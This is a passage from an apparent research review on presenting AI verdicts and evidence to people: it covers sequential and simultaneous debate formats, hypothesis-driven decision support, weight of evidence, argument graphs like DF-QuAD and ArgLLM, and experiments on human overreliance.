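In a sequential format, the second advocate reads the first one's argument before writing and has the last word. When Carro and colleagues tested this format in 2025 with a model as judge, the second advocate had a significant advantage in five of the six pairings of models. In a simultaneous format, each side writes its current turn without seeing the other's. The two separate prompts that Si and colleagues used are a one-turn version of this, with the drawback that neither paragraph answers the other.

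Writing the two cases simultaneously also lets the designer swap their order, whereas swapping a sequential exchange would put a reply before the argument it answers. Suppose, for illustration, that readers are right 80% of the time when the true case comes first and 60% when it comes second. An experiment that always put the true case first would find 80% accuracy, while one that used each order half the time would find 70%. Swapping keeps order from distorting the average, but each reader still sees only one order and is affected by it. A model judge can read both orders, and the designer can treat its verdict as unreliable if it changes between them.

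The order of the passages in the prompt may matter too. In *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026), Google's Gemma 4 favoured the first of two conflicting documents in all ten conditions tested. The size of the effect varied about fivefold with small changes in wording, so a designer cannot measure it once and correct for it everywhere.

### Whether to show the AI's own answer

Showing the AI's verdict lets readers take the AI's track record into account, but they may also anchor on the verdict and read the two cases less carefully. In *First Impressions* (2026), an experiment with product reviews, an AI summary influenced people's attitudes and purchase intentions more when they saw it before the user reviews than after them. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. The experiment tested summaries of reviews rather than verdicts on factual claims, but its result favours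 showing the AI's verdict after both cases, ideally with the AI's accuracy on similar questions.

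## Numerical evidence for and against each option

Some displays never show the AI's own answer. Miller argues for them by comparing two imaginary friends, both with good judgement. Bluster always says which decision is right and then defends it. Prudence asks what the other person has in mind, then gives the evidence for and against that option and any alternatives, but rarely gives an opinion. Miller thinks that most AI decision tools resemble Bluster and should be more like Prudence, which is the idea behind hypothesis-driven support.

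Miller's mock-up of a tool for diagnosing skin lesions lists seven possible diagnoses and highlights three as likely. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma sees that the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support that diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can check the other diagnoses in the same way before deciding.

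The proposal rests on a view of how people make good decisions. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to an early conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. An AI recommendation replaces the doctor's first idea, whereas a tool like Prudence helps the doctor test it.

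Miller recommends this approach for medium- or high-stakes decisions that come up rarely enough to leave time for exploring options. It takes more work than a recommendation, and Miller concedes that people who ignore an AI's explanations may ignore its evidence too. Few such tools exist. *Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) presents a working version of the skin-lesion tool, but it tests only the accuracy of the tool's model, not whether the tool helps doctors.

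### Weight of evidence

To show evidence for and against an option, a tool has to work out how much each fact counts. One method is weight of evidence, which Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, trace to the philosopher Charles Peirce in 1878 and the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. The weight of an observation *x* for a hypothesis *h* is:

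log[P(*x*|*h*) / P(*x*|not *h*)]

P(*x*|*h*) is the probability of observing *x* if *h* is true, and P(*x*|not *h*) is its probability if *h* is false. A positive weight supports the hypothesis, and a negative weight counts against it. If a fever is twice as common in people with flu as in people without it, a fever has a weight of log 2, or 0.69, in favour of flu. (All logarithms here are natural.)

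By Bayes' rule, the log odds of the hypothesis after the observation equal the log odds before it plus the weight. If several observations are independent, their weights add up.

Suppose that half the houses in a town are expensive. A new kitchen is found in 60% of the expensive houses and 20% of the others, and 30% of the expensive houses and 50% of the others are more than 50 years old. For an old house with a new kitchen, the weights in favour of "expensive" are:

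- new kitchen: log(0.6 / 0.2) = +1.10
- more than 50 years old: log(0.3 / 0.5) = −0.51

The total is 0.59. The prior odds are even, so their logarithm is 0 and the posterior odds are e^0.59, or 1.8 to 1. The probability that the house is expensive is 1.8 / 2.8, or 0.64.

If 10% of the town's houses were expensive, the weights would be the same, but the probability would be only 0.17. A reader who sees only the weights could easily conclude that the house is probably expensive. People often neglect base rates, so it helps that a display can show the prior odds on their own line, separate from the weights. But readers must then know how to use the prior odds. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues interviewed ten machine-learning practitioners who tried their tool. Most could use it to answer questions, but some struggled with prior probabilities.

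### What the independence assumption costs

Adding the weights is exact only if the observations are independent, both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. Otherwise the sum can count the same evidence twice. Suppose owners in the town always renovate the kitchen and bathroom together, so each house has either both new or neither. Each feature then has a weight of +1.10. With even prior odds, adding them gives odds of 9 to 1, or a probability of 0.90. But the bathroom adds no information once the reader knows about the kitchen, so the right probability is 0.75. The display would show two supporting bars without indicating that they represent the same fact.

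Alvarez-Melis and colleagues explain that the exact method calculates each weight given the observations already counted. Whichever the tool counted first, the kitchen or the bathroom, would get +1.10, and the other would get 0. The total would be right either way, but the size of each bar would depend on an arbitrary order.

With three or more options, a simple sum of weights is usually only an approximation. For example, "not expensive" might cover both cheap and mid-priced houses. Even if two features are independent within each of these groups, they are usually not independent when the groups are combined, because one feature gives a clue to which group a house belongs to and therefore to the other feature.

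### House prices: a gain over recommendations

*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested hypothesis-driven support with 302 people recruited online. For each of 12 houses, participants saw six features, such as age and construction quality, and divided 100 points between a low, a medium and a high price according to how likely they thought each was. The AI, a naive Bayes classifier that assumes independent features, was wrong about six of the houses.

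One group saw the AI's predicted price range and the weight of each feature for that range. A second group saw the same weights but not the prediction, so they did not know which range the weights referred to. The hypothesis-driven group could use a menu to see the weights for each of the three ranges, but did not see the prediction. For the groups that saw no prediction, overreliance means choosing the AI's hidden answer when it was wrong.

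| What participants saw | Brier score | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and its evidence | 0.290 | 74% | 18% |
| Evidence for an unnamed option | 0.295 | 54% | 41% |
| Evidence for every option | 0.267 | 53% | 24% |

Evidence for every option gave a significantly better Brier score than either alternative and took no longer. Compared with a recommendation, it reduced overreliance by 21 percentage points but raised underreliance by 7 points.

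The middle group's overreliance was almost the same as the hypothesis-driven group's, which suggests that hiding the prediction, rather than showing evidence about the other options, reduced overreliance. That evidence seems to have helped mainly by reducing underreliance, from 41% to 24%. However, people in the middle group often ignored the weights because they could not tell what the weights supported, and judged from the house's features instead. The experiment had no group without AI help, so it cannot show whether any of the displays was better than no AI help.

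Le and colleagues scored the likelihood that each participant assigned to their chosen answer. All three average scores are worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. Participants were too confident, given how often the AI was wrong about these houses.

In a follow-up experiment, 95 other people explained their choices. The hypothesis-driven group, which saw evidence for every option, mentioned the evidence more often than the other groups on 10 of the 12 houses. They also noticed when two price ranges had similar support and treated the choice as uncertain. But one house had what Le and colleagues call deceptive evidence. Every feature supported a medium price and there was strong evidence against a high one, but the true price was high. Everyone in the hypothesis-driven group chose medium.

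This failure occurs because the same model supplies the evidence and makes the hidden prediction. When all the options are equally common, the model predicts the one with the most total evidence, so a careful reader who compares the totals will tend to reach the AI's answer even when it is wrong. Hiding the prediction protects readers best when the evidence for the options is close enough to make them hesitate.

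### Incomes: no gain

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no such benefit. In the experiment, 375 participants in Germany each judged four people. For each person, they saw 20 characteristics, such as age, education and number of children, and estimated the probability that the person earned more than the median income. Participants could earn up to £6 for accurate estimates. The AI was right about 15 of the 20 people in the set, and its probabilities had a Brier score of 0.178.

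The evidence came from SHAP, which divides a model's output into a contribution from each feature. Participants saw the contributions for and against a high income as bar charts with a written description. One group saw this evidence automatically, while another had to press separate buttons to see the evidence for and against, which is closer to Miller's proposal.

| What participants saw | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
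|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence, shown automatically | 0.185 | 56 |
| No AI help | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in Brier score were not statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that the displays were equally good, because having only four estimates per person made the scores noisy. Based on the averages and spreads that Kornowicz reports, the gap between the best and worst groups is about three times its standard error. That gap is the largest of the ten between pairs of groups, so chance could still account for some of it. At the least, the experiment gives no reason to expect that evidence on request helps.

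Only 57 of the 91 people in that group (63%) opened both sides in every round. When participants described how they had decided, those in all the AI groups mentioned about 1.6 to 2.0 of the person's characteristics on average, compared with 3.1 among people without AI. Kornowicz suggests that they had handed some of the thinking over to the AI, which hypothesis-driven support should prevent.

### Why the results differ

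The share of AI errors may explain most of the conflict. In the house-price experiment, the AI was wrong half the time. If people responded the same way to a more accurate AI, the 21-point gain on wrong answers and the 7-point loss on right ones would cancel out at an AI accuracy of about 76%. The true break-even accuracy is probably lower, because some people who rejected a wrong price range will have picked the other wrong one. Kornowicz's AI was right 75% of the time, so we would expect little or no benefit there based on the results of Le and colleagues.

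A newer experiment fits this explanation. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme, with help from GPT-4 output that was right 70% of the time. By the same calculation, evidence without a recommendation should raise accuracy by less than 2 percentage points, which would be hard to detect. They found no significant difference in Brier scores between any of the groups, including one with no AI. People took 48.5 seconds per decision when they explored the evidence, compared with 28.9 when they saw only a recommendation.

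People who saw an AI recommendation needed less evidence before they said that a theme was present, even if they could also explore other interpretations. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept about the same threshold as people without AI. Benk and Miller call the lower threshold a "hidden bias" because it changes which errors people make without changing their overall accuracy.

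Whether the shift is harmful depends on the task. People without AI were already reluctant to say that a theme was present, so a lower threshold may have brought them closer to neutral. The shift would matter more where false alarms are especially harmful, as when an investigator identifies a suspect. Benk and Miller also conclude that expertise gives no protection, but their "experts" were members of the public who knew more than other participants about this kind of puzzle.

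The tasks differed in other ways that could matter. House prices had three possible answers, while the income and word tasks had two. When there are only two answers, evidence for one is evidence against the other, so an ordinary explanation that includes both supporting and opposing features already contains everything a hypothesis-driven display can show. Each option's evidence adds new information when there are three. Kornowicz's participants also had 20 features to weigh instead of six. Or extra analysis may add little on tasks like this. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), analysis written by a language model did not significantly change accuracy or reliance when people predicted incomes or whether offenders would commit further crimes.

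The recommendations also differed in usefulness. Le and colleagues gave people only a price range, whereas Kornowicz gave them a probability they could copy into their answer. Someone who copied it every time would have an expected Brier score of 0.178, better than the average in every group except the one that saw only recommendations. The income experiment therefore compared evidence with a more useful recommendation.

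Kornowicz points out another difference between the experiments. Le and colleagues' house-price experiment displayed the evidence for one option from the start, while the buttons in the income experiment kept it hidden until pressed. This difference is only partial, since the house-price participants also had to use a menu to see the other two options. Within the income experiment, people who saw the evidence automatically scored better than those who had to request it (0.185 against 0.230, where lower is better), but no better than those with only a recommendation. Hidden evidence therefore cannot explain the whole conflict. The on-request group also scored worse than people without AI, which may well be chance. Unread evidence cannot explain that result, because someone who never presses the buttons is in the same position as someone without AI.

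Neither experiment varied the quality of the evidence, so its effect is harder to judge. Kornowicz notes that the AI was not much better than the participants, since 44% of those working alone had better Brier scores than it did. Evidence from such a model could not have improved their estimates much. Yet the house-price model was wrong on half the houses, and people still scored better with its evidence than with its recommendations. People seem to need evidence that looks weaker when the model is wrong. An experiment could test this by varying the AI's accuracy and the strength of its evidence separately.

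### Clinicians under time pressure

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested a related approach with 35 clinicians trained in trauma care. They saw 12 simulated emergencies based on real cases of injured children, and had about two minutes per case to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. In some cases, a display collected the important findings as a narrator reported them. In others, the same display added an AI's risk estimates and recommendations at the end, and 75% of the recommendations were correct.

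With the findings alone, the odds of a correct decision were 1.26 times the odds without AI, but the 95% confidence interval (0.79 to 1.98) includes 1, which means no effect. With the recommendations as well, the odds were 1.80 times the odds without AI (1.21 to 2.70). The direct comparison between the two displays was inconclusive.

The recommendations may not have caused all of that improvement. Many clinicians settled on an answer before the recommendation appeared. Those early answers were right 64% of the time in the cases with recommendations and 55% in the cases with findings alone, although the two displays were identical up to that point. After a correct recommendation, clinicians switched from a wrong answer to the right one in only 15 of 306 decisions. Chance or differences between the cases could have produced part of the gap.

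The experiment is also an imperfect test of hypothesis-driven support. The display summarised the patient's condition without sorting the findings into evidence for and against each treatment, and the clinicians had no time to explore each option in turn. Miller's proposal is for slower decisions, such as diagnosing a skin lesion, where a specialist can form a hypothesis and then look for evidence against it.

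## Argument graphs that compute a verdict from pros and cons

An argument graph is a set of arguments joined by attack and support links. A computer applies a fixed rule to the graph to work out which arguments to accept or how strong a claim is, whereas displays of numerical evidence leave the reader to weigh the pros and cons. Readers can see the inputs to the calculation and, in some systems, change them.

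### Attack and defence

The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published the basic theory in 1995. Dung's graphs ignore the content of the arguments and record only which ones attack which. Take three arguments about the claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune:

- A: The claim is true, because only Voyager 2 has flown past Neptune.
- B: The claim is false, because scientists have proposed more missions to Neptune.
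- C: A proposed mission is not a visit.

Suppose argument B attacks argument A, and argument C attacks B. Nothing attacks C, so we accept it and reject B. A then has no accepted attacker, so we accept A too, and in Dung's terms, C defends A.

A set of arguments is acceptable as a whole if no member attacks another and the set attacks everything that attacks a member. A and C together pass. A and B fail because they conflict, and B alone fails because C attacks it and it doesn't attack C. The most cautious way to choose a set is to start with the arguments that nothing attacks, add any argument whose attackers the set already attacks, and repeat until none are left to add. The result is called the grounded extension, which here is A and C.

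Sometimes two arguments attack each other, as ChatGPT's two paragraphs about Joe Torre's ranking did. The grounded extension contains neither argument, so the question stays open. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) breaks such ties by having a model rate each source's credibility, so that only the more credible source attacks the other.

One of their questions was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole through a man's oesophagus. A news headline described a burn, but the body of the same report described a tear caused by vomiting. A language model given only the retrieved passages answered yes. The credibility model rated the body text 0.62 and the headline 0.40, so the grounded extension kept the body text. The language model correctly answered no when it was also given the ratings and the list of accepted passages.

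This raised accuracy from 78.2% to 80.3% on the dataset where sources conflicted most often, but lowered it slightly on the other two. With ten passages per question, the grounded extension contained every passage in 73% to 94% of cases, depending on the dataset. In those cases, it did not help in choosing between them.

### Support links and scores

A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework extends Dung's graphs to show when one argument supports another and how strong each argument is. Each argument has a base score between 0 and 1 for its strength on its own, and a scoring rule adjusts this score for the arguments that support or attack it.

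One of the most popular rules is DF-QuAD, which Rago, Toni and colleagues published in 2016. It first combines the attackers. If their strengths are *v*₁ to *v*ₙ, the combined attack *a* is:

*a* = 1 − (1 − *v*₁)(1 − *v*₂)…(1 − *v*ₙ)

The combined support *s* comes from the supporters in the same way, and either figure is 0 if there are no arguments of that kind. If *b* is the argument's base score, its final score is:

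- *b* + (1 − *b*)(*s* − *a*) if support is at least as strong as attack
- *b* − *b*(*a* − *s*) if attack is stronger

The score therefore moves from *b* towards 1 or 0, and a larger gap between support and attack moves it further. Suppose a claim starts at 0.5 and has a supporter at 0.8 and an attacker at 0.6. Its final score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60. A second attacker at 0.5 raises the combined attack to 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. This equals the support, so the claim returns to 0.50.

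Now someone adds a counterargument with a score of 0.7 against the first attacker. The calculation starts at the outermost arguments and works inwards. The first attacker's score falls from 0.6 to 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.18, the combined attack falls to 1 − 0.82 × 0.5 = 0.59, and the claim's score rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.605.

That does not mean the claim is 60.5% likely to be true, because DF-QuAD, unlike weight of evidence, does not follow from the laws of probability. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026), which uses a similar scoring rule, describes its results as comparison scores rather than calibrated probabilities.

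### Language models that build the graph

In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) had language models write the arguments and the base scores, a method they call ArgLLM. They prompt the model once for a short argument supporting a claim and once for a short argument attacking it. The model may answer "N/A" if it finds no valid argument. In a deeper version, the model also writes one argument supporting and one attacking each of these two arguments.

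Given a separate prompt, the model then rates from 0% to 100% how confident it is that each argument is compelling. These ratings become the arguments' base scores. The claim's base score is either a neutral 0.5 or the model's confidence that the claim is true. DF-QuAD computes the claim's final score, and the verdict is "true" if that score is above 0.5.

The researchers tested seven models on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, StrategyClaim requires several steps of reasoning, and MedClaim comes from medical board exams. They also tested GPT-4o on MedClaim. For comparison, they asked each model for a direct answer, a confidence score alone, and an answer after step-by-step reasoning (chain-of-thought). The table gives some results for graphs with one supporter and one attacker.

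| Claims and model | Direct answer | Chain-of-thought | Confidence alone | Graph, neutral start | Graph, starting at the model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulClaim, Mixtral | 77% | 76% | 77% | 72% | 81% |
| TruthfulClaim, GPT-4o mini | 78% | 79% | 79% | 74% | 81% |
| StrategyClaim, GPT-4o mini | 77% | 75% | 74% | 66% | 74% |
| MedClaim, GPT-4o mini | 74% | 72% | 71% | 62% | 71% |
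| MedClaim, GPT-4o | 85% | 85% | 82% | 74% | 83% |

Freedman and colleagues' method performs about as well as chain-of-thought, as they conclude, but only when the claim starts at the model's own confidence. Even then, adding the two arguments to the confidence score raised accuracy by an average of only 0.3 percentage points across all 22 combinations of model and dataset. When the claim started at a neutral score, the graph was about 6 points less accurate than a direct answer.

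With a neutral start, the verdict depends only on which of the two arguments the model scored higher. The method then discards useful information about which verdict is likely to be right, as a reader does when comparing two arguments and ignoring the AI's answer.

These models are old, but Han and colleagues found a similar shortfall with a recent one, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They used 2,186 questions about the outcomes of debates, such as which side gained more audience support or won a Supreme Court case. The model was right 74.4% of the time when it answered directly and 65.7% with ArgLLM and a neutral start. These questions ask what people decided, not whether a claim is true, so they don't directly test fact-checking. For fact-checking, Han and colleagues tested ArgRAG, which builds a graph from retrieved passages. With ten passages, it was 3.5 to 16 points less accurate than a model given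 the same passages directly.

Han and colleagues also designed a better graph for the debate questions. The language model writes arguments from each speaker's perspective, and a second model supplies the claim's starting score. This method reached 78.4%, compared with 77.0% for the second model alone and 74.8% with a neutral starting score. The graph helped most when the second model was unsure. When that model was at least 80% confident, the graph corrected 25 of its errors but introduced 33 new ones.

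The formal calculation itself seemed to help. When a language model read the same arguments and gave its own verdict, its accuracy was 73.9%, or 75.1% if it also saw the links and scores. This supports the division of labour in *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026), where a language model generates the arguments and a formal solver determines which are acceptable.

### Contesting a verdict

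A person can contest a verdict by changing part of the graph and having the computer recalculate. In one example from Freedman and colleagues, the system wrongly rejected a claim because of an attacking argument with a score of 0.9. The argument contained a fallacy, and lowering its score to 0.5 changed the verdict to "true".

A person can also add an argument. In the worked example, adding a counterargument raised the claim's score from 0.50 to 0.605. If that person also distrusted the supporting argument and cut its score from 0.8 to 0.5, the claim's score would fall to 0.455 and the verdict would become "false".

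*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) describes a website that supports both kinds of change. Users can move a slider beside each argument or press a button to add a supporter or an attacker. They can also upload documents for the model to use, or type new information into a chat for the system to turn into arguments.

Freedman and colleagues prove that with DF-QuAD, adding or strengthening an argument on the claim's side cannot lower the claim's score, and adding or strengthening one on the other side cannot raise it. An argument that attacks one of the claim's attackers counts as being on the claim's side.

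However, the change may have no effect. If one attacker already has a strength of 1, the combined attack is 1, and further attackers make no difference. *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) compares DF-QuAD with another popular rule, quadratic energy. Only quadratic energy satisfies a strict version of this property, which rules out most cases where a change has no effect.

The proof also does not show whether a change makes the verdict more accurate. Marking down a sound argument by mistake moves the score just as reliably as marking down a fallacious one. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) provides an algorithm that starts from the score a user wants and finds changes to the link strengths that would produce it. That makes sense for the paper's example of film recommendations, which should reflect the user's tastes. For a factual claim,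 it would let people work backwards from the answer they prefer.

Correcting the graph for one case usually doesn't change the graph for the next. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) addresses this with ArgEval, a system tested on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model builds a general graph for each treatment from clinical guidelines, and the system removes the arguments that don't apply to a given patient. Changing an argument in the general graph therefore affects every later patient to whom that argument applies, which the paper calls global contestability.

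After examining the output for one patient, they adjusted the scores of arguments about a high dose of radiotherapy and clarified the wording that the system used to recognise tumours unsuitable for surgery. Across 360 invented patients and nine treatments, the share of scores that matched the expected recommendation rose from 80.1% to 87.8%, about the same as when the language model scored each treatment directly.

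The size of the gain is partly due to the design of the test. The test patients covered every combination of a few characteristics, and a third of them had a tumour in the location addressed by the second correction. The scoring was also lenient. After the first correction, the original patient's radiotherapy score was only just below 0.5 but still counted as "not recommended". A measure of how well the system ranked the treatments improved less, from 0.965 to 0.978 out of 1. A mistaken correction to a general graph would also affect other patients.

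### Graphs that produce the verdict and graphs that explain it afterwards

An explanation is faithful if it describes how a system reached its answer. The paragraphs that ChatGPT wrote for Si and colleagues are not faithful, because a separate prompt produced the verdict. Chain-of-thought may not be faithful either, since the written steps can omit things that influenced the answer. ArgLLM calculates its verdict from the arguments and scores, so the graph is a faithful explanation of that calculation.

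A designer could instead ask a model for its verdict and then have it draw a graph of pros and cons. This graph might look identical to one that computes the verdict, but the model didn't use it to reach the verdict. A reader could therefore contest the graph, and even delete every supporting argument, without changing the verdict.

Some systems fall between these cases. In the method that Han and colleagues used for the pepper question, the graph selects passages, but a language model makes the final decision. The model can disregard the selected passages, so the graph only partly explains the decision.

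Even when the graph produces the verdict, it doesn't show how the model chose the base scores. A reader can see that an attacker has a score of 0.9 but not why. The same applies to the claim's starting score, which can matter more than the arguments. Freedman and colleagues illustrate their method with the claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works. The supporter scores 0.85, the attacker scores 0.70, and the claim ends at 0.75. Under DF-QuAD, those two arguments would raise a claim from a neutral 0.5 to only 0.575. To reach 0.75, the claim must have started at about 0.71, so most of its final score came from the model's initial confidence, which the graph doesn't explain.

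A completely faithful graph can also be useless to a reader. Nobody could check an answer by reading through a neural network, yet Yin and colleagues point out in their work on contestability that some neural networks are argument graphs of this kind, with neurons as arguments and connections as links.

### Where the base scores come from

The theory requires base scores but does not specify how to choose them. Most of these systems get them by prompting a language model. Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* that asking the model directly worked better than considerably more complex ways of measuring its uncertainty.

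But the scores depend heavily on how the scoring prompt is worded. In a pilot test with Mixtral on 200 claims, Freedman and colleagues tried three scoring prompts while keeping the prompt for writing arguments the same. With a neutral starting score, accuracy ranged from 56% to 71%. The prompt they eventually chose asks for one number for both whether an argument is correct and how well it supports or refutes the claim. An argument can be true but irrelevant, so a reader who sees a low score cannot tell whether the model rated the argument as incorrect or as weak support or refutation. Han and colleagues scored the two qualities separately, which raised accuracy by 1.7 points.

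Training can improve the scores. In *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026) trained a scoring model to give base scores that lead to correct verdicts. They used the language model Qwen3-8B and allowed three verdicts: true, false and uncertain. The table shows results on 750 claims from existing datasets and on 1,746 real-world claims from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset. The AVeriTeC figures are averages of the accuracy for each verdict, so guessing would score about 33%, as it would on the other set.

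| Source of the verdict | 750 claims | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|
| Graph, every base score fixed at 0.5 | 55.5% | 40.5% |
| Graph, base scores from asking the model | 58.5% | 40.6% |
| Graph, trained base scores | 67.7% | 46.0% |
| Direct answer, untrained model | 63.5% | 45.4% |
| Best direct answer after training | 65.9% | 48.5% |

If every base score is 0.5, the verdict depends only on how many arguments the model wrote for each side. Using the model's own scores instead improved results by just 3 points on one set and almost nothing on the other, so its judgements of individual arguments added little beyond the count.

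Training the scorer made the graph about as accurate as direct answers, but it made the scores harder to interpret. A reader would naturally take a high score to mean a good argument, which was less true after training. In a test of whether the scores ranked arguments by quality, the correlation with the expected order was 0.88 for the untrained model and 0.71 for the trained scorer. Additional training on ranked and reworded arguments raised the correlation to 0.92, but accuracy on the 750 claims fell to 58.4%.

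Rewording an argument without changing its meaning can also change its score. The untrained model's scores typically varied by about 0.11 across rewordings of the same argument. In the worked example with one supporter and one attacker, raising the attacker's score by that much would lower the claim's score from 0.60 to about 0.55. Training reduced the variation to between 0.07 and 0.09.

### Repeated arguments and rival scoring rules

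DF-QuAD counts two arguments separately even when they make the same point. In the worked example, a supporter at 0.8 and an attacker at 0.6 gave the claim a score of 0.60. If the model adds a reworded copy of the attacking argument, also at 0.6, the combined attack rises to 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. The claim falls to 0.48 and the verdict changes to "false", although the reader has learned nothing new. The same double counting happens when a new kitchen and a new bathroom are counted separately even though owners always renovate both.

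The original ArgLLM limits the risk by allowing only one supporter and one attacker for each argument. The 2026 version prompts the model for as many different arguments as it can produce, which makes overlap more likely. A designer could merge similar arguments before scoring them, but someone would have to decide which ones are similar enough.

The choice of scoring rule can also change the verdict. Quadratic energy adds up the strengths of the supporters and subtracts those of the attackers. If the result is *E*, the argument's score moves from its base score towards 1 or 0 by the fraction *E*² / (1 + *E*²). The two rules give different results for the worked example:

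| Graph | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|
| Supporter at 0.8, attacker at 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Second attacker at 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Counterargument at 0.7 against the first attacker | 0.605 | 0.495 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the claim in the final graph counts as true under DF-QuAD and false under quadratic energy. The main reason is that the counterargument cuts the first attacker from 0.6 to 0.18 under DF-QuAD, but only to 0.40 under quadratic energy. Both numbers are correct under their own rules, which rest on different assumptions about how much a counterargument should count.

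*Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* (2026) also reports that existing rules can give opposite results. In one example, an argument keeps the maximum score of 1 regardless of its attacker's initial strength.

In the 2024 experiments, switching between DF-QuAD and quadratic energy never changed accuracy by more than 5 points. But those graphs were too small to compare the rules well. With one supporter, one attacker and a neutral start, the two rules always give the same verdict. In the 2026 experiments, which allowed more arguments, Freedman and colleagues retrained their scoring models for quadratic energy. One model's accuracy on the 750 claims was 68.0% with quadratic energy and 58.4% with DF-QuAD, but neither rule was consistently better. Someone who contests a verdict can change the scores and arguments, but would rarely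 know enough to question the rule.

### Do people understand the graphs?

The few relevant user studies mostly examine how people reason about arguments rather than whether graphs help them check AI answers. In *Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks* (2019), 61 undergraduates read sets of arguments about a fictional island. For example, one argument relied on information from an islander called Hans, and another attacked it by claiming Hans was untrustworthy. The students marked each argument "accept", "reject" or "undecided", first alone and then after discussion in groups of about three. Of the six formal rules in the study, the grounded extension and a rule called CF2 best predicted their judgements.

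The students' judgements resembled what a cautious rule would compute, which is encouraging for Dung's approach. But the fictional setting kept general knowledge out of the task, whereas people who check a real claim often use what they already know. The students also judged arguments only as accepted or rejected, so the study does not show whether people would agree with scores such as 0.605.

People may not see the same links between statements. *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* (2017) asked people without training in argumentation to identify the relations between statements in a dialogue. It distinguished the intended graph from the graphs participants produced, and made another version that included reasons participants added themselves. Participants' positive links could mean either that one statement supported another or defended it against an attack. A system that draws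 these links automatically could therefore show a graph that does not match how its readers understand the arguments.

Graph size is another obstacle. Dejl and colleagues limited ArgLLM-App to two layers of arguments to avoid overloading users, but it allows up to four supporters and four attackers for each argument. At the maximum settings, the screen would show the claim, 8 arguments about it and 64 arguments about those. The simplest two-layer graph has only seven boxes, which is easier to read but leaves little room for complicated evidence.

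None of the papers on ArgLLM, ArgEval or ArgLLM-App reports a test with users. Freedman and colleagues left human evaluation to future work in both 2024 and 2026, and the researchers themselves made the corrections to ArgEval. It is therefore unknown whether ordinary users would find the faulty argument, change the right score or accept the number at the top. An experiment could show the same arguments to three groups, one as plain text, one as a graph without a verdict, and one as a graph with a computed verdict that users could change. Including claims on which the computed verdict is wrong would show whether the graph helps people notice errors or makes the wrong answer more convincing.

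## Experiments with both cases side by side

Researchers have tested a format without the scores and links of an argument graph, in which people read one plain paragraph for each side. Si and colleagues compared this format with one-sided explanations, using text that GPT-3.5 wrote in July and August 2023. They divided 80 people into five groups of 16, and each person judged 20 claims, half of them true, from a pool of 200. Checking each claim required at least two different sentences from Wikipedia.

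One group saw only the claims. Another also saw a one-sided explanation with the AI's verdict, and a third saw a case for each side but no verdict. The other two groups saw Wikipedia passages, one with the one-sided explanation and one without it. The group given passages alone was about as accurate as the group given the one-sided explanation alone.

### The gain and the loss

The table shows how often readers were right on the 78% of claims where ChatGPT's one-sided explanation gave the correct verdict, and on the other 22%. It gives the same split for readers who never saw the verdict.

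| What readers saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Both cases | 73% | 56% |

Compared with a one-sided explanation, showing people arguments both for and against the AI's answer raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 14 points when the AI was right. Both differences were statistically significant.

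On the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, people without help were right about half the time. The one-sided explanation lowered accuracy to 35%. People who read both cases were right 56% of the time, which is not clearly better than no help in groups this small. The second case therefore helped mainly by keeping readers from being misled, and did much less to help them identify the truth.

The sizes of the gain and the loss are uncertain. ChatGPT was wrong about 44 of the 200 claims, so each reader saw only four or five of those 44, and each group's accuracy on them is calculated from about 70 judgements. The 95% confidence intervals, based on the spread between readers, are about 4 to 38 points for the gain and 4 to 24 points for the loss.

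Later experiments support the finding that one-sided explanations mislead people. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 308 people, in which explanations made participants rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. In the user study in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), explanations sped up checking but led to excessive reliance and lower accuracy.

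Under the signal-detection model, 73% accuracy would imply a *d* (the average advantage of arguments for true answers) of 0.87 if readers had known nothing about the claims, and 56% would imply only 0.21. ChatGPT's arguments for the false side were nearly as convincing as those for the true side on the claims where readers most needed to notice a difference. The true values are harder to estimate because readers did know something about some of the claims.

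### How readers chose between the cases

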